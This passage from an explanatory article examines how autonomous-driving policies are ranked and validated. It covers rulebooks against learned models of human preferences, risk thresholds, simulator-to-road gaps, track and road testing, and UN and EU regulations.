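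The researchers combined the votes on all the pairs into a score for each drive, and counted a model as correct if it picked the drive with the higher score. The rulebook was right on 78.9% of the pairs it could compare. It couldn't compare 118 pairs, mostly because it doesn't rank passing too close on the left against passing too close on the right. For these, the researchers used a small decision tree trained on the data.

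| Model | All pairs | Pairs where over 90% of people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook plus decision tree | 78.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 86.4% |

The figures for all pairs have margins of 2 to 4 percentage points, so only the random forest's lead over the rulebook looks substantial. The median annotator agreed with the combined verdict 84.1% of the time. The rulebook did well for a ranking that nobody fitted to the data, especially since the trained models had learned from the same crowd that judged them.

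The last column shows that the rulebook got about 100 of the 763 nearly unanimous pairs wrong, roughly twice as many as the random forest. Some of these errors came from badly set thresholds. In one pair, the rulebook preferred a car that changed lanes to leave more room for pedestrians on the pavement, and none of the 14 annotators did. Other errors came from the strict ranking itself. In one pair, the first car passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, and the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook chose the first car because it ranks driving on the correct side above keeping clear of other vehicles, but all the annotators chose the second.

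But accuracy counts every pair equally, and some mistakes are much worse than others. In a pair where one drive hit a pedestrian and the other hit a vehicle, both the random forest and the logistic regression ranked the drive that hit the pedestrian higher. The rulebook can't make this mistake if its inputs are right. More votes might not have corrected the other two models, since 5 of the 34 annotators also chose the drive that hit the pedestrian.

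Those five may not have seen the collision, since the renderings didn't always show one clearly. Helou and colleagues say this made the annotations worse, and that comfort and speed are also hard to judge from a simulation. None of the 14 rules covers comfort, though the researchers saw signs in the data that one should. The scenarios had no traffic lights, stop signs, bicycles or bad weather, and other road users didn't react to the car.

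Covering more situations would take more rules, and a longer list is harder to rank. Fourteen rules already make 91 pairs to put in order. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark, sorts its rules into groups, such as safety-critical rules and passenger comfort, and ranks the groups. It treats this order only as a baseline, because different driving contexts call for different priorities.

Helou and colleagues suggest that a rulebook could ignore a violation of a higher rule if it is smaller than a threshold learned from data. That would fix the problem with the pair in which one car strays slightly, and it seems harmless for lane markings. For collisions, viewers' answers would again determine how much danger is acceptable.

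### How much risk may a car accept?

Strict priority works better for judging a finished drive than for choosing a policy. Most finished drives contain no collision, so the lower-priority rules determine their ranking. But any policy that moves the car has some chance of causing a collision. If collision risk comes first and any difference counts, a policy that keeps the car parked ranks above every policy that drives, and one that crashes once in 1,000,001 trips ranks above one that crashes once in a million, even if its trips take an hour longer.

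A defender of rulebooks can reply that the top rule needs a threshold. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, replaces each violation score with

$$\max\{\rho(r) - \gamma,\ 0\}.$$

Here $r$ is the uncertain violation, $\rho$ measures its risk, such as by the average or the worst case, and $\gamma$ is the acceptable level. All plans with risk below $\gamma$ count as equally good on that rule and are compared on the next one.

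In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 m/s detects pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. Slowing down makes it more likely that one of them will step out, because it looks like an invitation to cross.

| Plan | Chance that someone steps out | Speed if the car hits them | Lower rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s | Traffic flow |
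| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | No collision | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep going, move over 1 m | 0.1% | No collision | Lane keeping |

Two developers with the same ranking can build cars that behave very differently, depending on what they tolerate and how they measure risk. If a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable, the car should keep going. If not, it should move over if the rulebook tolerates a deviation of 1 m, and otherwise brake hard to a stop, because lane keeping ranks above traffic flow and comfort here. If the developer measures risk by the worst case, slowing gently is the best plan at some thresholds, even though it is ten times as likely to hit somebody as keeping going.

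The threshold also has to suit how often the situation arises, because a limit that seems strict for one manoeuvre can allow a dangerous amount of risk over a year of driving. The probabilities in the example are invented, but if they were real, a car that kept going past ten such groups a day would hit somebody about every 100 days.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends the method from single plans to whole policies. The algorithm divides the possible settings into boxes and calculates the risk at the centre of each. It assumes a known limit on how fast risk can change between settings. Suppose the risk at a box's centre is 3 units above the threshold and can't fall by more than 2 anywhere in the box. If some setting elsewhere meets the threshold, the algorithm can discard the whole box. If no setting does, it looks for the lowest risk. Both the limit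 and the risk at each centre would be hard to establish for rare crashes.

Under either version, a policy gets no credit for being safer than the threshold. With a limit of one crash per million kilometres, a policy that just meets the limit and arrives a second sooner ranks above one that crashes once every ten million kilometres. The rule is meant to stop people trading safety for speed, but it still allows that trade, even for a tiny gain in speed, as long as the crash rate stays within the limit.

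A finite exchange rate avoids this, because every reduction in risk is worth something. The objection is that it puts a price on injury, but Knox and colleagues point out that governments already do so when they weigh the cost of safety measures. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life, meaning one death prevented among many people who each face a small risk. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing the whole driving reward in money, and argue that with correct weights, minor goals such as saving fuel would hardly affect the number of collisions.

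That may be true of fuel, but it is doubtful for time. At NHTSA's rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, the risk of death costs about 9 cents per kilometre. The National Safety Council puts the cost of American crashes in 2024 at $559 billion, including medical bills, lost wages and damage. This adds another 11 cents per kilometre, though the two figures partly overlap. Suppose a faster policy saves two minutes on a 20 km trip and raises the risk of every kind of crash by 10%. The extra risk costs about 38 cents. If an hour is worth $20, the two minutes are worth 67 cents, so the faster policy scores higher under the formula. If all American traffic made the same trade, about 3,900 more people would die each year.

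Defenders of prices can say that people make such trades whenever they drive instead of staying at home, and that leaving the price unstated only hides it. Defenders of priority can answer that someone who chooses to drive accepts the risk for themselves, but here the passenger saves the two minutes and a cyclist may get the injury. Adding up the gains and losses in money for everyone on the road doesn't settle whether that is fair.

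The two approaches can be combined. A rulebook's top rule could cap the crash risk, with separate caps for pedestrians and cyclists so that gains for passengers can't offset harm to them. A lower rule could add up the monetary costs of travel time and the remaining risk, so that risk below the caps still affects the car's choices. Somebody would have to answer publicly for the caps and the monetary values, which comparisons of clips can't supply. The comparisons can still help with choices that keep the risk within the caps, such as whether to brake gently for longer or firmly for less time before a red light.

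## Does a ranking of policies made in a simulator hold on the road?

A cap on crash risk protects people only if crash rates in the simulator resemble those on the road. The simulation gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in a simulator and how it behaves on the road.

Some of this gap is harmless. If $R$ is a policy's true quality and $e$ is the simulator's error for that policy, the difference between two policies' simulated scores is

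$$S_A - S_B = (R_A - R_B) + (e_A - e_B).$$

As with viewers' ratings, a simulator error that affects every policy equally doesn't change the ranking. The simulator reverses the order of two policies only when its errors favour the worse one by more than the real difference between them. This can easily happen, because policies depend on different parts of the simulation. One policy may brake late and so depend on an accurate model of tyre grip, while another may depend on realistic camera images.

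### How a simulator can reverse a preference

Vehicle dynamics are the rules for how the simulated car responds to steering, throttle and brakes. Suppose two policies approach a stationary queue at 20 m/s, and policy A starts braking 30 m away while policy B starts 45 m away. If the simulated tyres allow braking at 8 m/s², both cars stop within 25 m, and A looks better because it keeps its speed for longer. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², stopping takes 40 m. B still stops in time, but A hits the queue at 10 m/s.

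Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, found large errors in CARLA's dynamics. They compared the simulator with a real Mini Cooper doing J-turns, in which a reversing car spins 180° and drives off forwards. The real car turned 179° and 171° in its two runs, and the simulated car averaged 182°, counting only turns within 10° of the target. Peak lateral acceleration was 1.6 and 4.9 m/s² in the real car and 17.0 m/s² in the simulated one, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

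The real car was going more slowly, which explains part of the difference. But it rolled 8 to 11 times as far as the simulated car, which cornered harder and should have rolled more, so the simulated suspension is probably too stiff. In this simulator, hard cornering would appear to cause almost no discomfort if a developer measured discomfort by roll, but an unacceptable amount if they measured it by lateral acceleration.

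Sensor images are another source of error. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulator's images. Their steering network first drove a real Volkswagen along a 450 m residential street in Munich at 20 km/h and completed all three runs. In a CARLA copy of the street with CARLA's ordinary images, the network crashed or left the road in all three runs, after about a fifth of the route. With images reconstructed from the real recording, it completed all three. A developer who relied on the ordinary images would have rejected a policy that could drive this street.

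In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the simulator reversed the order of two driving programs. The researchers tested them on a small-scale car that had to avoid obstacles on an indoor track. One was an end-to-end network trained on real camera images. The other was a modular program, which detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path around them. On the harder of two obstacle layouts, they failed this often:

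| Test | End-to-end network | Modular program |
|---|---|---|
| Real car, real sensor data | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |
| Simulated car, simulated sensor data | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
| Real car, simulated sensor data | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| Real car, real sensor data with virtual objects added | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |

The modular program beat the network in the simulator but lost to it on the real track. The order was still wrong when a real car used simulated sensor data, but it was correct when most of the sensor data were real, so the simulated sensor data were the main problem. When the researchers gave the modular program the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs. Its weakness was therefore in detecting obstacles, which the simulated depth data had hidden.

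The samples are small. Even if the two programs were equally likely to fail on the real track, the modular one would have all four failures about 10% of the time. In another room, the simulator was wrong in the opposite direction. The network failed all three real runs there but none of the three simulated ones, so a developer couldn't correct the results by adding a fixed allowance for the network.

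Errors can also come from how the simulator models other road users. In the driving test of Astudillo and colleagues, the white car is scripted and can't react when the red car follows too closely. A real driver might slow down, change lanes or brake sharply. A policy that tailgates therefore benefits from the short gap in the simulator without facing the reactions it could provoke on the road.

Scripted traffic can also make a good policy look bad. Suppose a car merges at 10 m/s, 5 m ahead of another car doing 15 m/s, and accelerates at 2 m/s². If the other car keeps its speed, it would gain 6.25 m on the merging car before their speeds matched, so they collide. If its driver slows at 1 m/s², it gains only 4.2 m and they don't. With scripted traffic, a policy that waits for a larger gap will rank higher, even if passengers and other drivers would be happy with the earlier merge. Programming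 the other cars to react helps only if they react as people do. If they always give way, pushy policies will score too well.

Finally, even a simulator that reproduced every scene perfectly could give the wrong ranking if the developer chose the wrong mix of scenes. Suppose policy A fails in 1% of motorway scenes and 6% of junction scenes, while policy B fails in 2% of motorway scenes and 3% of junction scenes. If 80% of the test scenes are on motorways and the rest are at junctions, A fails less often overall (2.0% against 2.2%). If the test has equal numbers of each, B fails less often (2.5% against 3.5%).

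The J-turn study shows how much the choice of tests can matter. The controller had a reported success rate of 90% under the conditions used to develop it. Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran it 1,152 times in CARLA, varying the weather, the starting conditions and two of the controller's own thresholds, and only 16.9% of the turns passed. The controller would probably do better than that on a road. In a quarter of the trials, the turn began half a second after the simulator had placed the car on the ground, and all of those trials failed. The car was probably still settling on its suspension after being dropped, which wouldn't happen to a real car at the start of a drive.

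The results also depended on the scoring rule. One pair of thresholds had the highest success rate of the twelve pairs, 54%, under a looser score that also counted any turning after the manoeuvre had ended. None of the 96 trials with those thresholds completed the turn under the stricter test.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The more policies we compare in a simulator, the more the best score tends to overstate how well that policy drives on the road. Suppose 100 policies are equally good on the road, and the simulator adds an independent error to each one's score, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest of the 100 errors averages about $2.5\sigma$, so the top score is too high by about that much, even though the policy that earned it is no better than the others. With 10 policies the average is about $1.5\sigma$, and with 1,000 it is about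 $3.2\sigma$.

If the policies do differ, choosing the top scorer still helps, but its score will exaggerate how good it is. Suppose the policies' true quality varies as much as the errors do. The top scorer of 100 will then appear $3.5\sigma$ better than the average policy but will really be about $1.8\sigma$ better.

A search algorithm can do worse than this, because it doesn't try policies at random. If the simulated tyres grip too well in one kind of manoeuvre, policies that use that manoeuvre will score too high, and the search will move towards their settings. But similar settings tend to have similar errors, so 220 clips from one search produce less inflation than 220 unrelated policies would.

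Re-testing the winner in a second simulator corrects its score if the two simulators' errors are unrelated, because the lucky errors that raised its first score don't carry over. If the errors are equally large but have a correlation of $r$, the second score is still too high by $2.5r\sigma$, or $1.5\sigma$ when $r$ is 0.6. Simulators that share a tyre model or a traffic model are likely to have correlated errors.

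This gives the developer a less biased score for the same policy, but to find a better policy, they have to re-test other candidates too. In the example with real differences, averaging the scores from two independent simulators for all 100 policies raises the winner's true advantage from $1.8\sigma$ to $2.0\sigma$. The new winner's average is still too high, by about $1.0\sigma$, because the developer has again picked the highest of 100. To get an unbiased estimate, they need another test that wasn't used to choose the winner.

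### From NAVSIM to Bench2Drive

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether driving methods rank in the same order on two benchmarks, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. NAVSIM is an open-loop test, which scores one short plan at a time. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test, where the car drives 220 short routes in CARLA and its actions change what happens next. Other traffic can react, and small errors can build up.

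They collected published results for 15 methods and found complete scores on both benchmarks for eight. They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

| NAVSIM score | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| Overall score (PDMS) | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
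| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

The overall score put 25 of the 28 pairs of methods in the same order as Bench2Drive did. An older measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, did much worse. In a separate set of seven methods, the one with the smallest distance had the second-lowest driving score.

All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on NAVSIM's collision measure, so there was little difference to detect, and the low correlation of 0.45 doesn't show that avoiding collisions matters little. With only eight methods, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9. Leaving out one method, SafeDrive, raises the correlation to 0.68.

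On NAVSIM, SafeDrive had the best scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but came third overall. It came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty for driving too slowly, but that is doubtful because, in their own data, SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than either of the two methods that overtook it on Bench2Drive. The version of the Bench2Drive rules used for these results also reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score. Chance may have played a part, since the same model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and SafeDrive was 7 points behind the next method.

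The correlation of 0.90 is encouraging for telling strong methods from weak ones, because the eight driving scores ranged widely, from 46 to 89. It is less helpful for choosing between the best methods, and the top two on Bench2Drive were in the opposite order on NAVSIM. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a method's training data or image-processing network may have differed between the two benchmarks, so its two scores may not come from the same trained policy.

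Agreement between the two benchmarks doesn't show how the methods would rank on a road. Both benchmarks multiply a car's progress by penalties for collisions and other violations, so some of the agreement may come from similar scoring. They can also leave out the same hazards. If neither includes black ice, a policy that brakes too late on ice can still rank first on both.

A score can be useful for choosing even if it ranks the options poorly. Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, trained a simple program to choose among 16 possible paths before the driving network had finished generating them. In the test with one camera, the program ranked the better of two paths higher only 65% of the time. Its top choice was still, on average, 0.67 m closer to the recorded drive than a random path, about a third of the improvement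 from a perfect choice. Choosing paths this way also raised the average driving score in closed-loop simulation.

### Simulations that don't repeat

The same policy can drive the same scene differently from one run to the next, so its score in a simulator is not fixed, as this section has assumed so far. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reported significant variation in CARLA across repeated tests from the same initial conditions. Later work by Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of CARLA driving scenarios may give inconsistent results, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). The rate depends on the set-up. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reported inconsistent results in 1% to 5% of tests, depending on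 what counted as a failure.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel among the causes of variation between simulator runs. The driving software can add its own variation. If it is delayed by a few milliseconds, it may receive a camera image one step later, brake later and meet the next car in a different position.

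Random variation between runs matters when a person compares one clip of each policy. Suppose policy A crashes in 10% of runs and policy B in 20%. The chance that only B crashes is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%, and the chance that only A crashes is 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. So in 31% of the pairs where exactly one clip contains a crash, the crash is A's, and the comparison favours the worse policy. Fixing the random numbers makes the clips repeatable, but the viewer still sees only one of the drives that each policy could have produced. Running each scene many times and comparing crash rates averages out this variation, but doesn't correct errors in the simulated tyres or images.

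Some researchers discard tests that give inconsistent results. This removes noise, but it also removes close calls, such as a scene in which a car sometimes just misses a cyclist, and two policies may differ in exactly those scenes. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead runs each test in more than one simulator and prioritizes tests on which the simulators agree. Agreement makes a reported failure more credible, but a policy's real weakness may appear in only one simulator.

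### Tests on tracks and roads

An early comparison with a full-size car comes from Fremont and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. A car running the open-source driving program Apollo turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed, hesitated and walked on. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of this scene and counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in 2% of them. They then ran seven versions on a Californian test track, 23 times in all. These four show the range of results:

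| Prediction from simulation | Closest distance in simulator (m) | Closest distances on track (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 |
| Unsafe | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
| Marginally safe | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 |
| Safe | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 |

The simulator predicted that eight runs would be unsafe, and five of them were unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs it predicted would be safe or marginally safe, 14 were safe. The simulator was therefore good at finding scenes worth testing, even though its distances for individual runs were often off by several metres.

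Part of the variation came from the track. The researchers started the dummy by hand, for example, because the equipment couldn't do it automatically. A single track run can therefore mislead as well. If the developer had run the second and third cases in the table once each, the "unsafe" case would have looked safer in 5 of the 12 possible pairs of results. More runs would help, but eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half a day to complete about 25 runs.

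The researchers also put the conditions measured on the track back into the simulator and ran each case five times. The simulated drives differed much less from each other than from the real one, so close agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that they are accurate. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope accurately.

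*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared three types of steering network on a 1:16 scale car and in a virtual copy of its track. The researchers distorted the camera images in 95 ways, such as adding blur or changing the brightness, and let each network drive one lap under each distortion. These are the numbers of laps completed without leaving the track:

| Test | DAVE-2 | Chauffeur | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
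| All distortions, simulator (95 laps) | 38 | 32 | 18 |
| All distortions, real car (95 laps) | 29 | 27 | 23 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation, simulator (15 laps) | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation, real car (15 laps) | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The overall order was the same on the real track, but the best network's lead over the worst shrank from 20 laps in the simulator to 6. Under changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, the network that did worst in the simulator did best on the real track. Someone using the simulator results to choose a network for a place with strong sunlight and deep shadows might have picked the wrong one. The researchers trained separate networks for the simulator and the real car, so some of the differences may come from training.

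The study also found that the uncertainty in a network's steering in the simulator can help decide which simulated successes to check on the real track. Of 86 successful simulated laps, 25 had a real counterpart that failed. Re-testing only the 42 laps with high uncertainty would have caught 21 of those failures.

More recently, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combined road drives with a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes. They looked at one policy's closest distance to another vehicle and its average distance from the lane centre. On both measures, the correlation between the simulated and real values was above 0.9. They used this to improve their estimates of the policy's average on the road:

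$$\text{estimate} = \bar F_{\text{road}} + \beta\left(\bar G_{\text{extra}} - \bar G_{\text{paired}}\right).$$

Here $\bar F_{\text{road}}$ is the average over the road drives, $\bar G_{\text{paired}}$ is the average when the simulator repeats those drives, and $\bar G_{\text{extra}}$ is the average over additional simulated scenes. The constant $\beta$ depends on how closely the simulated and real results agree. If every simulated distance is 2 m too long, both simulated averages are 2 m too long and the error cancels out. For the closest distance at intersections, 138 road drives and 781 extra simulations gave an estimate as precise as 807 road drives would have.

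This doesn't show that the simulator can rank policies. Cars come closer together in heavy traffic than on an empty road, both in reality and in the simulator, so the correlation could be high even if the simulator missed a half-metre difference between two policies. To compare two policies with this method, a developer would have to drive both on the road, because the correction for one may not suit the other. Luo and colleagues estimate averages and leave rare, severe outcomes to future work. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the extra simulations hardly helped, so a developer has to measure the correlation before relying on it.

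The full-size experiments in Munich and California, the J-turn tests and the NVIDIA researchers' road drives for *Sim2Val* each used a single driving policy, so they test whether a simulator predicts what that policy will do in a given scene. The direct evidence on whether several policies keep their simulator ranking comes from the two studies of small-scale cars, one of which found that the ranking reversed completely.

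### Simulators rebuilt from recorded drives

A reconstructed simulator is built from a recording of a real drive. Gaussian splatting, the technique in *Cam2Sim*, represents the scene as many soft, coloured 3D blobs. The program adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded camera images, and can then draw the scene from nearby viewpoints. This narrows the visual gap between simulation and reality, and the simulated car still responds to the policy's commands.

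Jannussi and colleagues measured realism in several ways, including the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistical features that an image-recognition network finds in two sets of images. A distance of 0 would mean that the features had the same average and spread in both sets. The distance from the real images was 246 for CARLA's ordinary images and 38 for the reconstructed ones. A measure of how different matching images look was also lower for the reconstructed images, at 0.49 compared with 0.76.

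Measures like these average over whole images, so they can miss the details that matter most for safety. A distant child covers only a few pixels, so removing the child from a few frames would barely change the score. In the rebuilt Munich street, the overlap with the recording was 0.85 for the road but 0.58 for the parked cars, where 1 is a perfect match. The simulator also left out moving road users, which Jannussi and colleagues plan to add.

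The car completed the route in the reconstructed simulator but drove it differently than on the road. It was outside the driving corridor for 67% of its simulated path, by an average of 49 cm, although it never left the corridor in the real drives. Its steering was also about a quarter less jittery in the simulator, so a comfort score measured there would have been too favourable.

Reconstruction may also favour policies that drive like the recorded car. The recording provides good evidence for views close to the original path, but less for views from, say, the far side of the road. A policy that pulls out early around a parked van could receive distorted images and drive badly as a result, while one that follows the recorded path receives clear images. Traffic is also a problem if it simply repeats the recording, as it did in the tests by Ren and colleagues.

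A generative world model is a neural network that learns from driving videos to produce the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's actions. It doesn't need a detailed map or a set of physical laws, and it can create far more varied scenes than a developer could record or build by hand. But objects may appear, change or vanish between frames, so a policy might brake for a pedestrian who shouldn't be there or accelerate when one disappears.

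Dangerous situations are particularly difficult for these models because ordinary driving videos contain few crashes. When a car cuts in sharply in these videos, the other driver almost always makes room. A model trained on them may therefore simulate drivers who make room for every reckless policy, however late it cuts in. The ranking could then favour the most aggressive policy, even if the images look realistic.

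Failed drives test a simulator better than image quality does. The car completed every real run in Munich, so even a simulator in which no policy ever failed would have matched those results. A developer could instead rebuild scenes in which one policy failed on a track and another succeeded, run both in the simulator, and count how often the same one fails.

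## What evidence does the chosen policy need before it drives in traffic?

After a search based on viewers' comparisons, the developer knows which controller setting people prefer in a few scenes in one simulator. Each further test puts the chosen policy in conditions that the selection didn't cover. The safest and cheapest tests come first, so that a bad policy fails before it can hurt anyone.

### From the simulator to the street

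The developer first freezes the policy and records every parameter, the software version and the car's sensors. Otherwise, the developer could combine results from slightly different policies as though they came from one. The developer also writes down, before testing begins, what will count as a failure in each test.

The frozen policy then drives new scenarios that neither the search nor the viewers used. These can reveal a policy that does well only in the scenes in which it was chosen. If the policy fails at a roundabout and the developer adjusts it until it passes, that roundabout has become part of the selection, and the adjusted policy needs to be tested on other new scenarios.

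A second simulator can catch errors in the first but not errors they share, so the developer also needs a test track, where the car uses its real brakes and sensors, and dummies can replace pedestrians. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires track tests, including one in which the vehicle in front brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. In the earlier example of two cars travelling at 25 m/s, the one behind needed a gap of 25.5 m because the one in front braked at 8 m/s². At 6 m/s², it would need only 12.5 m. A policy that follows at 20 m would therefore pass a test at 6 m/s² but crash in one at 8 m/s², so the developer should test the hardest braking that a car in front could manage.

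The next step is silent running, also called shadow mode, in which a human drives while the policy receives live sensor data and makes plans that the car ignores. This can show whether the policy misses pedestrians in real rain or would brake for shadows. But the test is open-loop, meaning the policy's plans don't affect what happens on the road. If the policy would have moved up to 15 m behind a lorry while the human stayed 40 m back, the log doesn't show what would have happened at 15 m. And when the policy and the human disagree, the human may be the one driving badly.

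In supervised road driving, the policy controls the car and a trained driver is ready to take over. Other road users now react to the policy's driving. Passengers feel the acceleration, so the developer can repeat some of the original comparisons with real rides and see whether people still choose the same policy. But the trained driver may prevent crashes by taking over, so the crash record reflects the car and the driver together.

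Limited service removes the supervisor but restricts the car to certain streets, speeds and weather. It can reveal problems that viewers comparing simulated clips had no chance to object to, because nobody thought to stage them. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), NHTSA, the American road safety agency, wrote to developers in July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares and traffic cones.

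Developers can also watch for warning signs before there are enough crashes to count. The European Commission tested two signs, distance to the vehicle in front and time to collision, on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online register of vehicle-regulation documents. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, distance would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. A driverless car may crash for different reasons from the drivers in that dataset, so the developer still has to check that these signs predict the policy's crashes.

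Any change after the freeze sends the policy back. How far depends on what changed, and a reasonable scheme would be:

| Change | Where testing starts again |
|---|---|
| Different following gap, or retrained network | Fresh scenarios |
| New camera | Silent running to collect real images, then fresh scenarios that use them |
| New brakes or tyres | Track tests to correct the simulated car, then fresh scenarios |
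| New town, or driving at night | Fresh scenarios from those conditions |

Engineers can often trace what one parameter in a small controller affects. In a neural network, fine-tuning on comparisons at junctions may also change how the car drives on motorways, so the developer still has to run the motorway tests even if nobody compared motorway drives.

### How many miles would be enough?

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, contains the best-known calculation of how far self-driving cars must drive to show that they are safe. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

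Driverless fleets are now much bigger than that. If 3,000 cars each drove 200 miles a day, they would cover the distance in 15 months. But a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and the developer would probably want to update the software several times before then. The evidence would then come from a series of policies, and how much of it carried over from one to the next would depend on how similar they were.

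Comparing a policy with human drivers on ordinary crashes takes far less driving. If the average American car is in a police-reported crash about every 430,000 km, a developer needs about 1.3 million km without one to show that a policy is no worse. Fifty cars driving 300 km a day would cover that distance in three months. A limited service could do this, but a clean record on minor crashes doesn't show that severe crashes are also as rare as they are with human drivers.

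Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), mostly from the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared crashes involving Waymo's cars with human crash rates in the same cities. The cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel by January 2025. The researchers estimated the human rates from police reports and traffic data, adjusting for where the cars drove. They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%.

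The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare even over this distance. Deaths are rarer still, and at the recent national rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles, average drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over the same distance. The human benchmark is also an estimate, since people don't report every crash to the police. In addition, the company was assessing its own cars. Even so, a reduction of this size is strong evidence that driverless cars can be much safer than human drivers on the streets they served. It isn't evidence that another developer's policy is safe, or that a new driving style passengers picked from clips is.

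### What regulators accept from a simulator

A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because some countries approve a type of vehicle before sale, while others, such as the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. UN Regulation 185, the text for countries that approve vehicles, isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

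The UN approach combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*.

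Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation at length, though the company sells tools for meeting it. Manufacturers must explain how they selected scenarios and set targets for covering the conditions in which the car will drive. Assessors then check whether simulation, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. None of the quoted paragraphs gives weight to viewers' preferences. The scenes in a preference study would also be a poor sample for showing coverage, because the algorithm picks them to learn what people prefer.

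To show that a simulator is credible, a manufacturer has to establish where its results can be trusted. A June 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools. GlobalAutoRegs reports that proposed guidance would also let assessors request extra tests and vary the starting conditions. These checks are a good defence against a policy that a developer has tuned, knowingly or not, to the scenarios in its own file.

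End-to-end networks may face further rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that it is hard to see how such networks reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. Preference training doesn't help with any of these problems. A developer can show that people preferred one path to another without knowing why the network chose it.

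**The European Union** already has binding rules. Under Regulation 2022/1426, a fully automated vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk" if the overall risk to its occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Simulations can contribute to the evidence, but the manufacturer has to produce a "simulation handbook" that justifies them. Among other things, it must:

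- compare the simulator with the real world on measures such as detection rates, speeds and time to collision;
- show that the remaining difference is acceptable for the purpose of the test;
- estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and structure of the model, and work out how much uncertainty this leaves in the results;
- keep every version of the tools that produced data for certification, and be able to repeat any random simulation exactly.

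If the simulation results are uncertain, the manufacturer may have to add a safety margin. Suppose the simulated car passes a cyclist with 1.5 m of clearance, but simulated clearances have differed from those measured on the track by up to 0.6 m. The manufacturer should then count on only 0.9 m. The approval authority can also run its own physical tests.

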